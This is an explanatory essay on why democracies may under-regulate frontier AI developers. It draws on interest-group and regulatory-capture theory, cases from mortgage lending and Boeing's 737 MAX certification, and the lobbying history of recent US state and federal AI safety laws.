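# The Political Economy of Frontier AI Regulation: Concentration, Interest Groups and Public Information

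## Why might a democracy regulate a dangerous industry too little?

Political economy is the study of how economic interests and governments shape each other. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied why elected governments sometimes regulate a dangerous industry less than the public would want. A legislature may reject a rule that would prevent more harm than it costs, or pass it and leave it unenforced. Most of this research concerned railways, trucking, medicines and pollution, but the question now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People can use one general-purpose model for many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. Much of the theory concerns rules that affect almost everybody a little and a handful of companies a great deal,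 as a rule about the safety of these models might.

By the simplest standard, a government regulates too little when it rejects, weakens or fails to enforce a rule whose benefits to everyone exceed its costs to everyone. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about which rules meet this standard, and a theory of lobbying cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Why small groups organise more easily than large ones

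*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, disputed an assumption political scientists had often made, that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. Olson argued that a favourable law benefits everybody in the group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member does best by leaving the work to the others. Economists call this free-riding. The temptation is strong in a large group, because one member's contribution hardly changes the result and one member's share of the gain is small. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise without selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members, such as a union's insurance scheme, or penalties for those who stay out.

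Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms a total of $10 billion and save 260 million adults a total of $20 billion. The country would gain $10 billion on net, so the government should adopt the rule. But the cost is $2 billion per firm, and the saving is about $77 per adult. Suppose a campaign can change the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. That campaign is worth $20 million to each firm and about 77 cents to each adult.

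The public's combined stake in that one point is $200 million, twice the firms' $100 million, so the public could outspend the firms if it pooled its money. Free-riding prevents this. One adult in ten would have to give the full 77 cents just to match a single firm, and each of those 26 million people would do better to keep the money and let the others pay. Even 77 cents overstates what a person would gain by acting, since hardly anyone can move the odds by a whole point. If someone's letter to a senator shifts the odds by one in a million, writing it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to them.

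The same reasoning applies to learning about the rule. The ten minutes it would take to read about it are worth more to a voter than anything one vote can gain, so each voter sensibly stays uninformed, however bad the result is for all of them. Economists call this rational ignorance.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann gives a real example, the US quota on sugar imports, which created 2,261 jobs at a net loss to the country of about $1.16 billion, or more than $500,000 per job. But she doubts that free-riding alone explains such policies. She puts more weight on information, because people notice how a politician treats their own industry long before they notice a small loss to everyone.

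The groups that organise seem to fit Olson's prediction only partly. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron, gives figures from a 2006 directory of lobbying in Washington. Corporations and trade or professional associations made up about 52 per cent of the organised interests, and public-interest groups 4 per cent. Yet the number of public-interest groups had more than doubled since 1981, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of Olson. Gunnar Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation, partly because a broad group has a legitimacy that an industry pleading its own case lacks.

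### Regulation as something groups compete to obtain

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) applied this reasoning to regulation, which he regarded as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. Many economists had regarded it as a remedy that governments apply for the public's benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to compel, which no company has, through subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers over cash subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

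Politicians need votes and money. One who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, while the voters spared the cost of those favours barely notice. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Stigler Center, traces this step of the argument to Olson's point that a small group of producers organises while scattered consumers do not. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, and that rules which burden the industry are exceptions.

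The evidence in Stigler's paper is thinner than the paper's fame suggests. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler reasoned that a state would allow heavier trucks if its farmers owned many of them, if its railways mostly carried goods over long distances (where trucks competed less), and if its roads were good. All three effects appeared for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for half of the variation in weight limits among the states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance. Stigler also tested the years in which states began to license barbers, lawyers and other occupations, and acknowledged that those results were weaker still.

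Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, gave the voters a larger part in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976). In Peltzman's model an official chooses a price, *p*, so as to win as much political support, *M*, as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit, *π*, and falls as the price goes up, because consumers also vote. The official keeps raising the price until the support gained from a little more profit equals the support lost among consumers:

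(change in *M* per unit of *π*) × (change in *π* per unit of *p*) = loss of *M* per unit of *p*

Profit peaks at the price the industry would choose for itself, so a small cut from there barely reduces profit but still pleases consumers. In Peltzman's account, the official therefore sets a lower price, *p*. The same reasoning applies if *p* is the laxity of a safety rule instead of a price. Firms get everything they want only when voters do not react at all.

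Peltzman's later view of Stigler is also less absolute. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hamper competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large established company can afford it far more easily than a small innovator. So a safety rule that burdens small firms most is not necessarily a bad rule, or one that large firms wrote. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly qualifies Stigler's legacy, arguing that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but regulation is not always worse than the problem it addresses.

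### Wilson's four cases

Stigler's account fits an industry that wants something from the state and meets no organised resistance. James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, thought this was one situation among several. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
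|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as railways and truckers did | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise, and somebody has to rouse the public, as with limits on factory pollution |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the winners lobby almost unopposed, as with a tax loophole | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, as with Social Security |

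In James Q. Wilson's scheme, a safety rule for frontier developers looks like entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies would pay and the public would gain. The "entrepreneur" is a senator, campaigner or journalist who makes a career or a cause out of an interest that nobody had organised. An exemption for those companies from an existing law looks like client politics. The companies should therefore find it easier to get a quiet exemption than to defeat a rule that a determined senator has made famous. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994, which is a challenge to the view that concentrated interests always win.

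Wilson did not offer a replacement for Stigler's theory. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book, reports that he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics about as useful as a single explanation of disease. Agencies also follow the norms of the lawyers, economists and engineers who staff them, and those officials use ideas they learned at college. Some of these forces lead to too much regulation. A drug regulator dreads approving another drug like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but has less to fear from the deaths of patients whom earlier approval of a medicine might have saved. DeLong notes that fear of scandal can make a defensive agency multiply its rules.

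Cameron objects to sorting policies by how their costs and benefits are spread, because that spread is itself a product of politics, since legislators decide who bears the costs. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents have organised into interest groups, meaning bodies that can reward or punish politicians with votes, money or publicity. Cameron's model of an interest group is the National Rifle Association. About 80 per cent of Americans in both parties favoured stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, but Congress voted the proposal down more than once. Cameron contrasts the association with the "future victims of gun violence", who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. People whom a future AI system might harm are in the same position.

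The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. The example of the five firms avoided this problem by assuming figures of $10 billion and $20 billion. No one has such figures for frontier AI, and estimates of the harm range from trivial to catastrophic. Wilson's four cases depend on how people perceive costs and benefits, so each side has good reason to try to influence those perceptions.

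### What counts as regulatory capture

Strictly defined, regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes a policy outcome against the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies a definition of this kind to AI. It excludes bad policy that the companies did not influence, as well as successful lobbying for policy that serves the public. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable, since the companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. People often use "capture" more loosely, for any policy that pleases an industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers have attached it to his name.

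Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should define the public interest in terms that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Every regulation redistributes income, so some group always benefits. Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from its effects does not meet this standard.

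The older literature on regulatory capture often cites a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission's supervision would satisfy the public while remaining almost entirely nominal. The letter is strong evidence of what Olney hoped for but, as Carpenter and Moss observe, it is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

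Carpenter and Moss concede that a standard this strict will miss some real cases, because companies seldom document their attempts to bend policy in their favor. For AI, the first requirement is the hardest to meet. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, and collected 14 different goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation and competitiveness, and a rule that serves one goal can hinder another.

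Capture takes two main forms. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or removes rules, while entry-barrier capture produces rules that burden new competitors more than established firms. The industries Stigler described wanted the second form, which many critics of AI safety laws also suspect. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that corrosive capture is probably now much more common, because modern health, safety and environmental rules cut across many industries and mostly add to their costs. Lobbyists can also unite an industry more easily behind a lighter rule, because every firm can gain from it, whereas a barrier helps some firms at the expense of others. In most of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts likewise worried about weak regulation or none, though most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

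Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a rule is still worth having after subtracting both its costs and what the public loses through capture from its benefits, and strong if it is not. In the example of the five firms, the rule has benefits of $20 billion and costs of $10 billion. If the firms win loopholes that cost the public $4 billion, the country is still $6 billion better off than with no rule, and the sensible response is to close the loopholes. If the loopholes cost the public $12 billion, the country would do better to scrap the rule or start again. Stigler's followers often concluded that a captured rule should be abolished, which makes sense only when capture is strong.

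### The power of knowing more, and of being ignored

Besides their advantage in money, companies usually know more about their products than officials or the public do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory of capture on this gap in "The Politics of Government Decision Making" (1991). Their model has a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, the agency sometimes finds out, and the legislature depends on the agency's report. When the legislature does not know, it has to pay the firm enough to cover high costs, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference. That firm would give up any amount less than the difference to keep the agency quiet, perhaps by offering a friendly official a good job later. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for disclosure, or by changing the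 firm's contract so that the firm gains less from secrecy.

In AI safety, the firm's secret might be that its AI model has a dangerous ability, or that a precaution costs less than the firm says. The firm's influence then comes from whatever officials cannot check for themselves. Carpenter and Moss complain that economic models of this kind have had little empirical testing. Their complaint is stronger for AI, because Laffont and Tirole never applied their model to that industry.

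Policy can favour business even when nobody behaves corruptly. Moss and Carpenter summarise the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, where a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest still has to get specialised information from business, and so ends up with policies that lean towards business. McCarty adds that these policies may be the best the public can get if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. An observer who sees only the policy cannot tell whether it results from this reliance on business for information or from regulatory capture.

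The remaining part of the theory is salience, the weight an issue carries when people decide how to vote. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject few voters follow, and found in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that business power falls as salience rises. On obscure issues, managers win through what Culpepper calls quiet politics. As Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) explains, they rely mainly on their lobbying capacity and on the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise. Once voters care, politicians who defer to managers risk losing support, so the loss of support on the right-hand side of Peltzman's equation is no longer close to zero.

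Business can win even when an issue is prominent. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes both outcomes in Switzerland. Business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but won a vote on an inheritance tax after its associations persuaded much of the press and the public that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Unity helped, because companies that disagree among themselves lose much of their influence over press coverage, and a government can play them off against one another. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) stresses that salience is socially constructed, so companies and their opponents can both work to change it. Low salience also gives an industry only limited protection, because a politician who fears voters' anger after an accident may act before they notice the issue.

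Delay also favours the companies, even if they do nothing to cause it. Carpenter and Moss note that the filibuster, the presidential veto and the need for agreement between two chambers make any change of policy difficult in the United States. A young industry usually starts with no regulation, so that is what persists while the companies grow. Suppose a rule would cost each of the five firms $2 billion today, but $6 billion once they have built their products around its absence. By then, lowering the chance that the rule passes by one percentage point would be worth $60 million to each firm. The firms will also have gained customers, employees and investors with their own reasons to oppose the rule.

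### Five conditions for lax regulation

Together, these arguments suggest five conditions under which lax regulation of frontier AI is most likely. None of the theorists lists them in this form. The conditions need not all hold at once, and each can be checked against evidence.

1. The firms organise. They want broadly the same thing from government and pay to get it. Evidence against this would be developers that spend heavily on opposite sides of the same bill.
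2. The public does not organise. No group can reward or punish politicians on its behalf at anything like the companies' scale. Well-funded campaigns for stricter rules, with victories to their name, would count against it.
3. Officials depend on the firms for information. They learn what a model can do mainly from the company that built it. The condition fails where governments have the staff, the access and the legal powers to find out for themselves.
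4. Salience is low. Voters may hold opinions about AI, even strong ones, but do not choose candidates by them. Polls that ask only whether people favour regulation cannot test this; elections that turn on the issue can.
5. Rules come too late. By the time a legislature acts, the companies have become rich enough, and enough people rely on their products, to make a rule much harder to pass than it would have been a few years earlier. Binding rules that take effect before the systems they cover are in wide use would be evidence to the contrary.

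## Have these mechanisms weakened regulation in other industries?

Mortgage lending and aircraft manufacture in the United States both came close to meeting the conditions for lax regulation. Large companies had much at stake, the rules were technical, and few voters followed them. Both industries also produced disasters, so researchers and investigators have studied them closely. This makes them useful but unrepresentative cases, because industries that lobby hard without causing harm rarely face an inquiry.

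### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), three economists at the International Monetary Fund, tested in *A Fistful of Dollars* whether lenders that lobbied Washington also made riskier loans. American companies have to disclose what they lobby about as well as how much they spend, so the economists could separate lobbying on mortgage rules from lobbying on other issues, such as money laundering. They matched the disclosures to the records of almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Between 1999 and 2006 the matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on mortgage lending and related securities. Most of it came from individual companies and only 8 per cent from trade associations, so the lenders with the most to gain paid for their own lobbying despite the incentive to free-ride.

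To measure risk, Igan and colleagues divided the size of each loan by the borrower's income. The average ratio was 1.97. Among lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules it was 0.15 higher, or about 8 per cent, after allowing for the lender's size and type of business, its borrowers' incomes and local conditions in each year. For a household earning $60,000, that means about $9,000 of extra debt. The lobbying lenders also expanded faster, and the share of their loans they sold to investors grew faster. Lenders that lobbied only on unrelated financial issues did not have higher ratios, which suggests the pattern has something to do with mortgage rules in particular. When states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied the most tightened their standards more than others did.

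These lenders did badly in the crisis but benefited from the bailout. By 2008, more borrowers had fallen behind on their payments in the areas where lobbying lenders had grown fastest relative to other lenders. In the month Lehman Brothers collapsed, the lobbying lenders' shares lost 37 per cent relative to those of other lenders, though they gained 27 per cent when the government announced its bailout. Fewer than 1 per cent of lenders received bailout money. Lenders that had lobbied were about 7 percentage points more likely to get it, and they received almost 60 per cent of the total.

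Igan and colleagues do not claim that lobbying caused the risky lending. A lender that already plans to make risky loans has more reason to lobby for loose rules. Some lenders may also have believed that house prices would hold up, and lobbied to tell legislators so. But the gap in loan ratios widened in 2005–07, when the housing market was already showing strain, and lenders who expected their loans to do well should have kept more of them than they did.

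The link from lobbying to legislation is weaker still. In the first half of 2002, for example, Citigroup spent $3 million lobbying against a predatory-lending bill and on related issues, and the bill never became law. Igan and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the bills for tighter regulation failed between 1999 and 2006, but so did about 95 per cent of all bills. Congress passed two acts that encouraged easier lending, but politicians in both parties wanted more Americans to own homes and might have passed them without any lobbying.

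### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought it. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not told pilots that the software existed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017.

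For more than 50 years the FAA has authorised aircraft manufacturers' own employees to do some of the checks on new aircraft on its behalf, because its staff is small and the manufacturers know their products. Its policy was to delegate familiar, low-risk work and review new or safety-critical designs itself. Oversight of the 737 MAX was lax by that standard. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the agency had at first kept for itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

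Boeing paid and managed these representatives. Designated engineers had previously dealt regularly with an FAA contact, but a programme the agency created in 2005 put Boeing managers between them. Information then failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to this too. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure".

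This resembles Laffont and Tirole's model, in which a firm gains by keeping an agency's informant quiet. In this case the informants already worked for Boeing, so the company did not need to promise anyone a job.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, concluded that this amounted to regulatory capture. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's structure did not give the representatives enough independence. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency can follow its procedures and still fail the public if those procedures leave most of the checking to the manufacturer.

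Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof also requires evidence that Boeing sought the change in policy and helped to bring it about, and there is some. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee, and expanded delegation following its recommendations. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in the 787 Dreamliner. But the FAA was short of engineers and had its own reasons to delegate, so Boeing's influence cannot explain the whole shift.

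Delegation also coincided with a very good safety record. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, yet US airlines had suffered only one passenger death since 2010. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent, which may be right. Even so, if there was capture, it was what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, because certification was still worth having. The sensible response was to repair the certification system.

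### Does money buy policy?

The evidence so far favours the view that concentrated interests get their way, but several large studies suggest otherwise, at least where money is concerned. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) rejects the popular idea that campaign contributions buy policy. It reports that individuals give more than special interests do, that contributions had not risen appreciably as a share of the economy in over a hundred years, and that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

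Simple comparisons of donations and votes are misleading because a senator from an oil state would probably vote with the oil industry even if it gave nothing. Once Ansolabehere and colleagues allowed for such differences among legislators and their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes. They see giving mainly as a form of political participation, which people do more of as they get richer. They think the main puzzle is why organised interests give at all.

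Their result has limits. It predates super PACs, which appeared in 2010 and can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It also concerns contributions, not lobbying, which Igan and colleagues put at close to 90 per cent of interest groups' combined spending on the two. Finally, recorded votes take place after legislators have decided which bills to drop and what the others will contain.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 policy issues on which Washington lobbyists were working and found that each side's resources only weakly predicted who won. On most issues, policy did not change at all over four years. Wealthy organisations often had wealthy opponents. Baumgartner and his co-authors also argue that existing policy already reflects the power of those who won earlier fights, so new spending has little further effect.

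That last argument makes the finding less reassuring, because an industry that got what it wanted long ago may gain little from this year's lobbying. The argument applies only partly to frontier AI, which has had little time to secure favorable policies. In either case, a large lobbying budget is poor evidence of influence unless someone has traced what the lobbying achieved.

### Comments on proposed rules

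Much regulation is written after a law has passed. A US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and must consider them before it issues the final version. This procedure leaves a public record of who asked for what, which should make industry influence easier to detect.

"A Bias Towards Business?" (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared comments with the rules that followed and found that agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other groups wanted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and notes that earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage. It reports that later work with more data supports the Yackees, finding that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments and that well-resourced commenters have more influence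 than others.

Love's newer study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which Tran and colleagues also summarise, complicates this. Agencies frequently cite comments when they explain a final rule, but about two-thirds of those citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this because they want a record that will stand up in court while they keep control of the policy. A citation is therefore weak evidence of influence. But the Yackees could still be right, because business may have won most of the changes that agencies did make.

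Agencies' responses also depend on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examines rules with an unusually large economic impact. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. Requests for clearer wording can still be important, since the definition of a covered product can determine which companies have to comply. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes research in which comments had more effect when they came from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

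Final rules can differ greatly from the proposals. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey) counts each separate instruction about what a company must, must not or may do, and finds that two-thirds of those proposed are missing from the final rule. The count alone does not show who removed them or whether the public lost anything.

Daniel Carpenter, of Carpenter and Moss, has long argued that agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes does not establish capture. Suppose an agency proposes that companies report accidents within 10 days, the companies ask for 30, and the final rule allows 30. The companies may have pressured the agency. But they may instead have shown that nobody can investigate an accident properly in 10 days, or a new administration may have wanted lighter rules anyway. Few studies of comments can rule out the harmless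 explanations. Tran and colleagues add that when researchers have used computers to analyse comments in bulk, the changes people asked for have turned out to be only loosely related, if at all, to the rules agencies adopted.

### When influence was strongest, and what disasters changed

Companies seem to have had the most influence over technical decisions that few outsiders watched, especially where they did part of the regulator's work. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that money had little effect on votes in Congress, which are public. By contrast, the transfer of certification tasks to Boeing made no headlines, and the people best placed to object worked for Boeing.

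Disasters remove that obscurity. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, following China, the European Union and Canada. The House committee held five hearings and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Congress then passed a bipartisan law, according to *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). The financial crisis similarly led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

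A law made possible by a disaster need not address that disaster. In the early 1960s, Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on the drug industry, which grew out of hearings on prices, was stalling until public concern over the thalidomide scandal revived it. The resulting 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws passed in alarm about a new technology tend to entrench the leading firms. A disaster also does not always weaken the industry concerned. For example, lenders that lobbied received bailout money.

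Warnings had much less effect when nobody had died. In 2013 regulators grounded the 787 Dreamliner after battery fires that killed nobody. Investigators later found that the FAA had missed a flaw in Boeing's safety assessment, yet over the next three years the agency delegated to Boeing most of the remaining certification work on the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the delegation programme in 2011 and again in 2015. In February 2017 three unions representing aviation staff warned that a company under financial pressure could not be relied on to find its own faults. The FAA certified the 737 MAX the following month, and did not ground it even after the first crash, which killed 189 people.

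## What rules do frontier AI developers face, and how did industry pressure change them?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a frontier developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. State laws on frontier safety mostly require companies to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union asks for more. Several of these laws began as stricter bills. Companies lobbied on nearly all of them, but they did not all want the same changes, and some of their biggest requests failed.

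### California

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. As amended, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Later American bills have copied this computing threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. An early version would also have created a new state agency and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

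Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with amendments. It asked for the agency to be removed and for the state to punish companies for harm they failed to prevent instead of policing their precautions in advance. Wiener made many of these changes in August. He removed the agency and the perjury clause, and the attorney general lost most of the power to sue before a model had caused harm or was about to. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with such risks. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it.

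The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public false confidence while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Most of the big companies got the outcome they wanted, but prominent Democrats in Congress and some AI researchers had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to tell how much the companies contributed to the veto. The August amendments are better evidence of influence, because Anthropic requested particular changes in writing and Wiener, the bill's sponsor, then made them. The amendments also weakened the bill, since a rule that the state can enforce only after an accident does less to prevent one. Wiener may have accepted this to get a bill that could pass.

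Newsom then asked a group of academics what California should do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, backed by outside checks on what companies disclosed. The final version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted only the transparency recommendation. A summer 2025 version also required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed federal or European safety agreements as already compliant.

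California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft.

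A company can comply with SB 53 without disclosing much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, whose published framework describes its precautions in cursory and general terms. He points out that California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied against the bill.

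Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text with California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

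RAISE is the clearest case of a frontier safety law that was weakened after legislators had voted for it. Governor Hochul said the changes were meant to give New York and California a shared standard, which is a reasonable goal. But California had already enacted its law, so the only standard the two states could easily share was California's, which was weaker than the bill New York's legislators had passed.

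Illinois then moved in the other direction. In 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors as well as publish plans. Bullock thinks the audit requirement is well designed but doubts it will work, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the law sets only vague standards, and Illinois has no explicit power to add detail by regulation. He expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them the least trouble.

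Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use AI systems for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations, and legislators later postponed it from February to June 2026 after businesses complained about the cost. xAI and the US Justice Department then sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected, so the original duties never took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably hastened the replacement, but Colorado had already postponed the original law before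 anyone sued.

### Attempts to stop the states

Many technology companies would rather have one federal law than many state ones, and have asked Congress for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. They want the federal law to be a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, rather than a floor, which permits them.

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, industry groups and some Republicans backed the moratorium. Governors, consumer advocates, child-safety groups and legislators from both parties objected that it would wipe out state protections before Congress had replaced them. After a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The margin is larger than the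 actual opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

In November, President Trump again pushed for federal preemption of state AI laws, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December because they did not have enough votes.

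Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The proposal does not repeal any state law. An executive order cannot do so either, and Congress has passed no statute that does.

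Pressure from Washington has worked better on states that were still deciding. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill similar to SB 53 but with added protections for children. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had written the bill, and a state House committee had approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

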